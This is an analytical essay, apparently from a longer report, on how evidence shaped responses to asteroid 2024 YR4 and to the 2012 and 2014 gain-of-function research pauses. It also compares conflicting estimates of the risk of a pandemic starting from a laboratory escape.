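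By the agreed thresholds, SMPAG should have started planning a mission, since the probability was over 1%, the asteroid was probably wider than 50 metres and the possible impact was less than eight years away. But its members met on 5 February and decided it was too early to recommend any mission. The thresholds were only guidance, and telescopes would be able to follow the asteroid until April or May, so waiting would cause little delay and would probably show whether it would hit. NASA declined to publish a map of where the asteroid might fall because it thought a map would draw attention away from the much larger chance of a miss. An amateur published one anyway, and Borzych reports that a newspaper redrew it to include countries the original had left out.

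Waiting turned out well, but it was risky. If the asteroid had faded from view while the impact probability was still several per cent, astronomers could not have observed it again until 2028, four years before the possible impact. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer who studied the options, found that a reconnaissance mission would ideally have launched in December 2025, but that nobody can currently prepare one so quickly.

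Borzych, whose review drew on interviews with 36 specialists, concluded that the international response had worked. In exercises, planners had usually started work on a mission at Torino level 1, but he thought the real case showed that this was too early. He was more critical of the alerts to observatories. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have measured the asteroid's distance far more precisely than an ordinary telescope, but only until about 29 December, and its operators were away for the holidays and did not know that the asteroid mattered. Had it not collapsed in 2020, the larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could on its own have achieved by 2 January the precision that other telescopes took months to reach.

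A few minutes of radar time might therefore have prevented a worldwide alert. Requesting radar time requires much weaker evidence than warning governments does. NASA has since tested automatic alerts for asteroids at Torino level 1. It published a separate study, *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, in January 2026.

After the danger to the Earth had passed, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon in 2032 rose to 4.3%. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) examined whether debris from such an impact could damage satellites orbiting the Earth. The thresholds did not cover lunar impacts, and neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor them. In February 2026 astronomers observed the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope, the only instrument that could still see it. In March NASA (2026) ruled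 out a lunar impact and predicted that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) also rules out any collision with the Earth in the next 100 years.

### Pushing an asteroid aside

Nobody had tried to change an asteroid's orbit until September 2022, when NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of a little over half a tonne into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. Each orbit had taken Dimorphos 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision shortened that by about 32 minutes. NASA had set the threshold for success at 73 seconds.

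The effect was large because the collision threw debris backwards, which pushed the asteroid forwards like the exhaust of a rocket. Engineers describe this with a simple formula:

Δv = β × v × m / M

Here Δv is the change in the asteroid's speed, v is the speed of the impact, m is the mass of the spacecraft and M is the mass of the asteroid. The factor β would be 1 if there were no debris. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) assumed that β was 3, which is within the range measured after DART. On that assumption, a spacecraft of tens to hundreds of kilograms, launched in late 2027 or 2028, could have moved 2024 YR4 by 1,000 kilometres by 2032. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so this would have prevented an impact only if the asteroid had been heading for the edge of the planet. A bigger shift would have needed a proportionally heavier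 spacecraft.

DART measured β on only one asteroid, and β depends on what an asteroid is made of. Even so, it replaced a calculation with an experiment, which is rare for a defence against a hazard of this kind. The planetary scientist Patrick Michel thought a mission against 2024 YR4 was "not infeasible", according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, but it would have left no room for error.

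### Why deflection needs stronger evidence than searching

Unlike searching for asteroids, trying to deflect one can do harm. If the push is too weak, the asteroid may still hit the Earth but in a different place, endangering people who were safe. A government might reasonably object to another country's mission for this reason, even if the mission would reduce the risk to the world as a whole.

In 1994, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued against building an asteroid deflection system in advance, because any technology that can push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth can also push a harmless one onto it. Far more asteroids pass close to the Earth than hit it, so there would be many more chances to misuse the technology than to use it for protection. An impact large enough to threaten civilisation is very unlikely in any given century, and Sagan and Ostro thought that a reckless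 leader or a terrible mistake might well be likelier. They wanted astronomers to keep searching and governments to wait until somebody found an asteroid that needed deflecting.

Critics replied that misuse would be much harder than defence. A mission to protect the Earth only has to make the asteroid miss, on any side. An attacker would have to steer it onto a small target, probably with several corrections over years, while astronomers watched. A country able to do this would probably already have nuclear missiles, which are faster and easier to aim. This is a good answer to the worry about an ordinary war, but it is weaker against someone who wants to destroy civilisation, and it doesn't rule out an accident.

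Supporters of early preparation also argued that a government may run out of time if it waits for a definite threat. This argument is unconvincing for most asteroids, because a good catalogue should give decades of warning. It is stronger for the rarer long-period comets.

The misuse of deflection technology is itself an unprecedented hazard. Sagan and Ostro had a plausible mechanism and distrusted some political leaders, but they had no record of past misuse comparable to the Moon's record of impacts. Their case therefore compares a risk that scientists had estimated with one that nobody could estimate. It is still a sound reason to delay building a deflection system, because an asteroid that is decades away leaves time to build one later, while whoever comes to power could use an existing system as a weapon. Governments have since done roughly what the two astronomers recommended. They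 have paid for searches and tested a deflection once, on a pair of asteroids that posed no threat, but they keep no deflection system ready to launch.

### Who would do it, and with what

In 2008 Congress asked the White House to recommend a federal agency to protect the country from an approaching asteroid and deflect it. About 13 years later, the American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* said that successive administrations had failed to respond.

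NASA leads the work in practice. In June 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* found that the agency had made significant progress but that multiple challenges kept it from fully meeting its goals. The space journalist Leonard David listed the report's recommendations, including a long-range plan for a sustainable programme, a proper governance structure for the planetary defence office, and a check that NASA's network of deep-space antennas could handle the data from NEO Surveyor, which the agency plans to launch no earlier than September 2027.

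That telescope and the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should together find asteroids about ten times as fast as current surveys. Specialists told Borzych to expect between several extra Torino level 1 alerts a year and one a month. He warned that NASA's planetary defence office has very few people to handle them, and few analysts can calculate these orbits. When wildfires closed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January 2025, NASA's calculations for 2024 YR4 depended largely on Farnocchia, who was working from his home in Idaho.

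## What evidence led to the gain-of-function pauses of 2012 and 2014?

The researchers' voluntary pause in 2012 followed two bird flu experiments that became public in 2011. To find out whether bird flu could cause a pandemic, the experiments created versions of the virus that might. Unlike studying an asteroid, this kind of research can add to the hazard it investigates. The government's 2014 pause followed accidents that did not involve enhanced viruses.

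### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 is a bird flu that scientists first identified in people in 1997. It rarely infects humans, and most of those who catch it have been in contact with birds. But about 60% of the people known to have caught it by 2012 had died. Until the two experiments, nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread easily between mammals.

Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. Each team modified the virus and found that it could then spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza in ferrets resembles influenza in people in some respects, so many scientists took the results as a sign that a human pandemic strain was possible.

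The World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 specialists in February 2012 to discuss the findings. Their report appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They concluded that relatively few genetic changes were enough to let the virus spread between ferrets, and that such changes could also occur in nature. They added that the studies did not estimate how likely that was to happen.

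The conclusion about a human pandemic depended on two inferences that the experiments did not test. A virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, and a virus that scientists can make in a laboratory may never evolve in the wild. The studies still made a pandemic strain more plausible. The researchers acknowledged in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) that nobody could test whether their viruses would spread from person to person.

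### Whether to publish the details

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board made a unanimous but nonbinding recommendation that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

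Its members explained in *Science* that they feared a person, group or government would use the details to make a similar virus. They cited the plague in medieval Europe, and smallpox and measles in the Americas, as examples of what happens when a new disease reaches people with no immunity. They called the potential harm unusually large but did not say how likely it was, since that depended on the intentions and abilities of unknown people. They also acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before.

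The WHO group thought withholding the details would not work. Health officials in many countries needed the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and no system existed for sharing them that widely while keeping them from everyone else. The teams had used familiar techniques, so other scientists could probably work out what was missing.

In March 2012 the US board reversed its advice after reading revised versions of the papers, hearing unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, and receiving a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers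 would not help anyone do harm in the near future. They also expected some benefit for disease surveillance and worried that secrecy would damage cooperation with other countries.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses did appear to combine the two properties. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along a different path and surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. The journals published the papers in May and June.

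The board still thought a pandemic strain was possible, but the majority had changed its view of how dangerous these particular viruses were and how useful the details would be. Some of the new evidence was secret, so outsiders could not judge whether it justified the reversal.

### The voluntary moratorium

While the argument over publication continued, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced on 20 January 2012 that for 60 days they would not make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They said that they needed to explain the work's benefits and that governments and organisations needed time to discuss what to do, but they did not accept that the work was too dangerous. NIH and other US agencies agreed to observe the pause in their own research and funding.

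The moratorium was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over because some countries had finished reviewing their safety rules and others nearly had. The United States had not yet finished its review. Its health department issued rules for funding such work on 21 February, and *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned, dates the end of the moratorium to that month.

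The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to resume the H5N1 research "premature and irresponsible", according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). He objected that no independent body had compared the risks with the benefits. A *Nature* editorial agreed that such an assessment was lacking, and suggested that formal risk calculations like those common in the nuclear industry would have improved the debate. It also said the year had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the safety measures.

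The researchers needed very little evidence to start the moratorium. They were responding to public alarm, and they expected to lose only two months of work. But the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when the moratorium should end, and they did not have to convince anyone who doubted that the work was safe.

### Accidents at federal laboratories

In the summer of 2014, news emerged of three failures at US government laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent out live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead. Deadly H5N1 had contaminated samples of a milder bird flu at the CDC. Workers at a Food and Drug Administration facility found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed about 35 years earlier. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

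None of the incidents involved modifying or building a potential pandemic pathogen, as Gerald Epstein notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). Epstein, a biosecurity specialist who attended the advisory board's 2014 meeting for the Department of Homeland Security, thinks the incidents mattered because the laboratories involved should have had some of the best safety procedures in the country. If accidents could happen there, they could also happen to a team working with an enhanced virus.

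This inference is reasonable, but it covers only part of the path to an accidental pandemic. For an enhanced virus to cause one, safety measures must fail, the virus must infect somebody, and that person must pass it on faster than health officials can contain it. The incidents were near-misses for the first two steps. They provided no evidence about the third step, spread between people, which makes an enhanced virus more dangerous than anthrax, which hardly ever spreads that way.

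The accidents also changed the debate. In 2011 the advisory board had worried mainly that somebody would misuse the published details. By 2014 critics were talking more about accidents, and Selgelid notes that the risk of accidents may be easier to measure. Laboratories can count infections and spills, but there is no comparable data on what future terrorists will intend.

### Two groups of scientists

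On 14 July 2014, the Cambridge Working Group (2014), made up of 18 scientists and other specialists, called for scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. The group wanted the limits to stay in place until someone had produced a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment of the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer ways of answering the same questions. It cited the recent accidents and reported that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. It argued that an accidental infection with a newly created, highly transmissible virus could start an outbreak that would be difficult or impossible to control. New strains of influenza, once established in people, had infected at least a quarter of the world's population within two years.

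The figure of two incidents a week is less alarming than it sounds because it covers all regulated pathogens, including many that do not spread easily between people. The group based its argument more on the size of the possible harm, which could make even a rare accident unacceptable.

Later that month 36 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, issued a statement under the name Scientists for Science. They were confident that dangerous pathogens could be studied safely and had to be studied to understand, prevent and treat disease. They thought the best protection was to run laboratories well and train their staff, rather than limit the types of experiment. They said virologists already worked under extensive regulation, unlike the genetic engineers who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to draw up rules for a new technology. They also argued that an assessment of risks and benefits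 was unlikely to be accurate, because the benefits of research often came unexpectedly and built up over time. If there was to be more discussion, they wanted a neutral organisation to host it and experts to assess specific experiments in existing laboratories.

Paul Duprex, a microbiologist who helped start the group, told CIDRAP that the Cambridge statement was one of several reasons for speaking out. He also complained of people "scare-mongering in the public" (*Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*).

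The two groups placed the burden of proof on opposite sides. The Cambridge group wanted evidence that the benefits outweighed the risks before the experiments continued, whereas Scientists for Science saw no need to stop work that regulators already supervised. The Cambridge group's standard could stop the experiments permanently, because it may be impossible to credibly estimate the risk of a pandemic that has never happened. The weakness in the Scientists for Science position is that if the benefits are too unpredictable to weigh against the risks, it is hard to be confident that they are larger.

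The scientists were less neatly divided than the two statements suggest. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan signed both. In a joint comment collected in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a co-author wrote that they saw important benefits in the research, worried about its safety, and did not support a moratorium. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall signed the Cambridge statement but told the advisory board that October that he strongly opposed moratoriums. He also predicted that no number from a risk assessment would settle the debate.

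### Earlier escapes from laboratories

Critics of the research could also point to earlier escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories. In 2003, laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan caught SARS but did not infect anyone else. In Beijing in 2004, the virus spread outside the laboratory, and the mother of an infected researcher died. These cases are stronger evidence than the 2014 accidents, because a respiratory virus infected laboratory workers and, in Beijing, spread to other people. But SARS was a natural virus, and health officials contained the outbreak.

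At the time of the 2014 debate, the 1977 influenza virus was the only one known to have spread around the world after what might have been an escape. That year, an H1N1 virus almost identical to strains from around 1950 appeared in China and the Soviet Union. Influenza viruses change constantly, so this one is very unlikely to have circulated unnoticed for more than two decades. Most explanations involve a stored sample. Some scientists suspect a laboratory accident, while others think a vaccine trial using the old strain is more likely.

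NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record two conflicting claims about laboratory releases of influenza. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, told the board that the risk of a release was not hypothetical, because the H1N1 virus had come from a laboratory in the late 1970s. Daniel Perez, a virologist at the University of Maryland, said that no one had died because a laboratory released an influenza virus. The evidence from 1977 does not settle which of them is right. If the virus came from a vaccine trial, the case still shows that a stored virus can spread worldwide, but it is much weaker evidence about laboratory accidents.

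Perez also observed that in more than 100 years of research on highly lethal bird flu, no outbreak in American poultry had come from a US laboratory. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital added that blood tests had found no infections among influenza researchers, even when safety rules were looser. This is useful evidence about bird flu in well-run American laboratories, but it is less reassuring about new viruses that spread more easily or about laboratories in other countries.

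### The reasons for the 2014 funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would stop new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012. The only reason NIH gave in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) was that recent accidents at government laboratories had "caused the federal government to re-assess the risk/benefit calculus" for this research.

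Officials gave the same explanation in a question-and-answer document that the U.S. Government (2014) released in November. They cited the year's accidents to explain both the timing of the pause and why it covered only three kinds of virus, which they had chosen because all three can cause severe disease and spread through the air. Andrew Hebbeler, a White House science official, told the advisory board that the idea for the pause had arisen amid the accidents, which had raised fundamental questions about the safety assumptions behind earlier funding decisions.

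Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist on the board, objected that such accidents could happen in any laboratory that handles pathogens. He worried that the government was singling out gain-of-function research for problems that other research had caused. His objection is a good one if the aim was to prevent accidents in general, since better training and inspection would prevent more of them. The government's choice makes more sense if the aim was to prevent the worst accidents. Officials had learned that they had overestimated laboratory safety, and that error mattered most where an accident could do the most damage.

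The ferret experiments had given officials a reason to worry about enhanced viruses three years earlier, but the government stopped funding such research only after the laboratory accidents. The asteroid search similarly gained support after a comet hit Jupiter. The accidents were better evidence than the comet because they bore directly on how well laboratories contain dangerous pathogens.

### "May be reasonably anticipated"

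Under the policy that the U.S. Government (2014) published on 17 October, the pause applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make one of the three kinds of virus more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. This wording set a low evidence standard for stopping research. Officials only had to think that somebody could reasonably foresee an experiment producing such a virus. They did not have to show that it probably would.

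The wording of the pause covered projects whose researchers could foresee that their work would enhance a virus, even if they had a different goal. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes the pause more narrowly, as covering projects intended to enhance a virus.

The test was also broad because any increase in harmfulness or transmissibility was enough, however small. It covered all mammals and all influenza viruses, including the mild seasonal kinds. Kanta Subbarao, an NIH scientist, told the board that the pause would halt her work on a way to test MERS treatments in mice while the disease was still infecting people. Others feared delays to vaccines and antiviral drugs. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist in the Cambridge group, welcomed the pause but thought it focused too much on harmfulness when transmissibility was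 the real concern. He also called the interruption of surveillance an overreach.

To protect surveillance, the government let researchers keep studying natural viruses unless their tests were likely to enhance the viruses. The pause also did not cover computer models or work on isolated genes. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Epstein stresses the word "urgently", because research that was necessary but could wait did not qualify. Scientists who wanted to continue an experiment therefore had to prove much more than officials who wanted to stop one.

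Casadevall complained that the government had not defined "reasonably anticipated". The phrase survived in later policies, and some researchers objected that nobody can know a new virus's properties before making it, which is why the experiment is needed. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast, because by the time the results are known the experiment has already been done. He is right, but that doesn't answer Casadevall's complaint, because two officials could still disagree about how likely an enhancement must be before it counts.

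The pause affected few projects. NIH initially identified 18 that might fall under it and wrote to the scientists in charge. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also counts 18 affected projects and reports that 7 later received exemptions, leaving 11. The government stopped work that it funded through contracts, but it only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The policy gave it no power over research it didn't fund. Officials hoped to replace the pause with a permanent policy within a year, but it lasted until December 2017.

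### What ferrets can show about people

Five days after the announcement, the advisory board returned to the question of whether results in animals applied to people, which the 2011 experiments had left open. Perez pointed out that researchers had made viruses that spread between ferrets and other laboratory animals, but had not tried to make one that spreads between people. Marcelle Layton, who was about to join the board, replied that this affected the benefits as well as the risks, because the experiments would be of little use and might even mislead if scientists didn't think the results applied to people.

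Kawaoka answered that animals were the best model available, and asked why anyone was worried about the experiments if ferrets were not a valid guide to people. Osterholm was willing to accept that the work was important for human health if the researchers acknowledged that their viruses might spread between humans.

Kawaoka is right that it is inconsistent to dismiss ferret results when discussing the benefits and rely on them when discussing the danger. Defenders of the research who do the reverse are equally inconsistent. A 50% chance that the ferret results apply to people would halve both the expected harm and the expected benefit to public health, so whichever was larger would still be larger.

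In 2012, the six dissenters on the board questioned whether the same virus would ever evolve in nature. If wild viruses evolve differently, health officials who watch for the changes seen in the laboratory may be looking for the wrong ones, and the experiments lose much of their practical value. The danger from an accident stays the same, because an escaped virus can spread whether or not it would have evolved in nature. But scientists' estimates of how likely an escape was differed enormously.

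## Why did estimates of the laboratory risk differ so widely?

In 2014, two critics of the ferret experiments put the chance that such research would cause a pandemic as high as 27% over ten years. A few months later, Ron Fouchier calculated that someone at his own laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Part of the gap arises because the critics' estimate covered ten laboratories and Fouchier's covered one. Most of it comes from different decisions about which past accidents to count and how far to trust safety measures.

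### The chain from an infection to a pandemic

Every estimate comes from a risk model with the same steps. A worker catches the virus, nobody notices in time, and the worker takes it home. The virus spreads to other people, health officials fail to contain it, and it goes around the world and kills some of those it infects. Analysts multiply the chances of these steps, and some then multiply the result by the number of deaths to get an expected loss.

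Accident records provide some data on the first step, but analysts need models for the middle of the chain. In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) simulated an escape in the Netherlands that began with one infected laboratory worker. Their results depended heavily on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. Without intervention, the chance of an outbreak was about 25% at a reproduction number of 1.1 and more than 80% above 2. Quarantine, contact tracing and school closures would contain over 90% of escapes, but only if the reproduction number was 1.5 or lower. In past influenza pandemics, it ranged from about 1.3 to 2.

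Merler and colleagues also found a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect the escape. For the less transmissible viruses, officials who recognised the escape in time almost always contained it, usually after only a few infections. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether anyone notices the first case.

### How the estimate reached 27%

The figure of 27% comes from Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. They started with a CDC report on American laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens. The report recorded four undetected or unreported infections between 2004 and 2010 at laboratories of biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. An average of 292 laboratories operated over those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the infection rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

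They then assumed that ten laboratories would do this kind of research for ten years:

P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^(10 × 10) = 0.18

The expression in brackets is the chance that one laboratory has no escape in one year. Raising it to the power of 100 gives the chance that none of the ten laboratories has an escape in ten years, and subtracting that from 1 gives an 18% chance of at least one escape.

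An earlier analysis by Klotz had put the chance that an escape through one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 1% and 30%, depending on the reproduction number, whether the worker travelled on crowded public transport, and whether acquaintances went into quarantine. Klotz and Sylvester used 30% for their worst case. They also replaced the 0.2% with 2.4% a year, a rate they derived from a government estimate for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape in ten years is 91%, and the chance of a pandemic is 30% of that, or 27%.

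The 27% therefore combines high values for two steps. Klotz and Sylvester called it a worst case but also "not improbable", and they gave little reason to expect both high values at once. The Kansas rate is also weak evidence of how often laboratory workers catch influenza, because it is an estimate of how likely foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock and hardly ever people, was to escape and cause an infection.

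The 18% estimate has better support because it rests on infections that happened, although there were only four. Klotz and Sylvester thought the estimate was too low. The CDC would not break down its 292 laboratories by safety level, so they had to divide the infections at level 3 laboratories by a total that also included levels 2 and 4.

### Expected deaths per laboratory

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (December 2014), Marc Lipsitch, of the Cambridge group, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, used the same four infections. They multiplied the 0.2% by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection would spread around the world, which gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. They called the calculation illustrative and invited others to challenge it.

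They also used a different accident record, from laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Workers there had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. From this rate, they estimated a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

To estimate the deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is roughly the death rate among people known to have caught H5N1. They reported that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, which gave an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

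The two lower figures are inconsistent, because 0.01% of 2 million is 200, not 2,000. The mistake seems to be in the 2 million. If 24% of 7 billion people catch a virus and 1% of them die, the toll is about 17 million, and 0.01% of that is about 1,700, close to the published 2,000. The upper toll is also slightly off, since the same inputs give about 1.6 billion. The expected losses therefore roughly match the inputs, despite the discrepancies in the pandemic tolls.

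Even within this one calculation, the highest expected loss is 700 times the lowest, mostly because nobody knows how deadly an enhanced virus would be in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why all their figures might be too high. Most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The figures might also be too low, because other countries may have looser standards than the United States.

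### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier objected that these estimates described average laboratories and ignored the precautions at his own. In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, went through the chain again for his facility in Rotterdam. None of the infections in the CDC report involved a virus, so he began with a rate of less than one infection for every 70,000 years that a person has access to such a laboratory. He then reduced the risk at each step:

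| Reason for the reduction | Risk divided by |
|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of the staff | About 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after a possible exposure | 5 |
| Less virus given off by vaccinated and treated workers | 100 |
| Quarantine after a possible exposure | 100 |
| Weaker spread because the virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 |

Together these factors divide the risk by about 3 million. Ten people had access to the facility, and Fouchier concluded that one of them would catch the virus less than once in a million years. Someone would catch it and pass it on "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years", which he called negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. A pandemic would be rarer still, since an infection can reach a second person without spreading worldwide.

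Fouchier admitted that nobody had measured how much the cabinets, equipment and training reduced the risk, and he assumed they reduced it at least tenfold. He also pointed out that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the past century, so the next one was far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. That is almost certainly true, but it doesn't settle whether to allow the experiments, because any pandemic they caused would add to the natural ones.

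### Which accidents count

*mBio* published Fouchier's article and a response from his critics at the same time. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly every step of his argument, starting with the accident records.

Fouchier had treated the lack of viral infections in the CDC report as evidence that they were rarer than one in 2,044 laboratory-years. But an event can be more common than that and still fail to appear. By a standard statistical rule, if an event hasn't occurred in n trials, its true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to 3 divided by n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is about 0.15% a year, not much below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace.

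Lipsitch and Inglesby added that workers had caught viruses in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom. They also thought it misleading to count everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, because some of them might rarely go in. They preferred the NIAID record, which counts hours worked. Its infection rate of about 1% per full-time worker per year is roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting figure.

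Fouchier had a reasonable argument for preferring the CDC data, which were more recent and so more likely to reflect modern safety practice. He was also right that an average can mislead when laboratories differ. But no single laboratory can produce enough evidence to show that it is exceptionally safe. A laboratory with ten workers would need 7,000 years to accumulate the 70,000 person-years he started from.

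All these rates also depend on people reporting infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that laboratories around the world under-report them and that a review had singled out the Netherlands, where Fouchier works, for poor surveillance.

### How much credit the safeguards deserve

The larger disagreement was over the safeguards. Lipsitch and Inglesby called both the factor of 10 for better facilities and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. From clinical studies, they estimated that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice. Many of the workers in the accident records had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the recorded rate of illness already reflects those measures.

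Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. But prompt treatment and quarantine both start only when somebody notices a possible exposure, so if nobody does, both fail. Fouchier answered that staff and electronic monitors checked the equipment, so an exposure was unlikely to go unnoticed. However, Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that had found no clear cause for most laboratory infections, which suggests that people often don't notice exposures when they happen.

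Some accidents would bypass the precautions. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they thought it was safe. If that happened in Rotterdam, the people exposed might be in another building, without the vaccine or sealed cabinets, and might not know they needed to quarantine.

Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably be less transmissible and less deadly in people. His critics noted that he had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He pointed out that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died, but there were only six, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that six survivors are compatible with a death rate of up to 46%.

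They also thought that this kind of doubt undermined the claimed benefits more than the estimated risk. If one in four of the viruses adapted to ferrets is dangerous to people and the other three are weakened, the risk is a quarter of the original estimate, which they still considered exceptionally high. But health officials who watched for the same changes in wild viruses would be tracking the wrong virus at least three times out of four. This weakens the case for the experiments but doesn't destroy it, because a warning that is right one time in four may still be worth having if responding to it takes few resources.

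Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one infection across 30 laboratories in ten years is 0.03%. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that an infection would cause a pandemic, and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. That gives 4,200 expected deaths over the ten years, or 14 per laboratory per year. He doubted that any ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

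An expected loss of 14 deaths is far below the 2,000 or more that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, but it is not negligible. The estimate of once in 33 billion years also requires accepting Fouchier's factors for what happens after a worker is infected. Of all his factors, these depend most on somebody noticing the infection.

### Two estimates for one laboratory in Kansas

The Department of Homeland Security had similar trouble estimating the risk from the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, the laboratory whose risk estimate Klotz and Sylvester used. The department was planning the facility in Manhattan, Kansas, for research on animal diseases. According to Klotz and Sylvester, the department's first assessment implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The National Research Council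 reviewed the assessment and thought the true risk could well be higher.

The department later lowered its estimate more than 600-fold, to 0.11% over the same 50 years. Better building plans can lower the risk, but the council's 2012 review criticised the calculation. It found that the new figure relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates", that the department had underestimated how much infectious material could escape, and that it had mishandled the ways one failure can depend on another. Lipsitch and Inglesby later made much the same complaints about Fouchier's figures.

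Klotz and Sylvester trusted the council because it had nothing to gain from the result, and they used the earlier estimate of 70% in their worst case. But an error in the second estimate doesn't make the first one correct. Nobody could check either estimate against experience, because the laboratory hadn't opened yet.

### The assessment that the government commissioned

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no stake in the result to assess the risk. During the funding pause, NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do the assessment under a $1.1 million contract (CIDRAP, *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*). The advisory board helped design the study and, according to its draft report (NSABB, 2016), issued a framework in May 2015 that NIH used to supervise Gryphon.

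Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) had separate parts on accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits. For accidents, the analysts used fault trees, which diagram how equipment failures and human mistakes can combine to release a virus, and then modelled how an infection might spread. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015), an update on the project, limited its scope to human health, so the results leave out economic damage.

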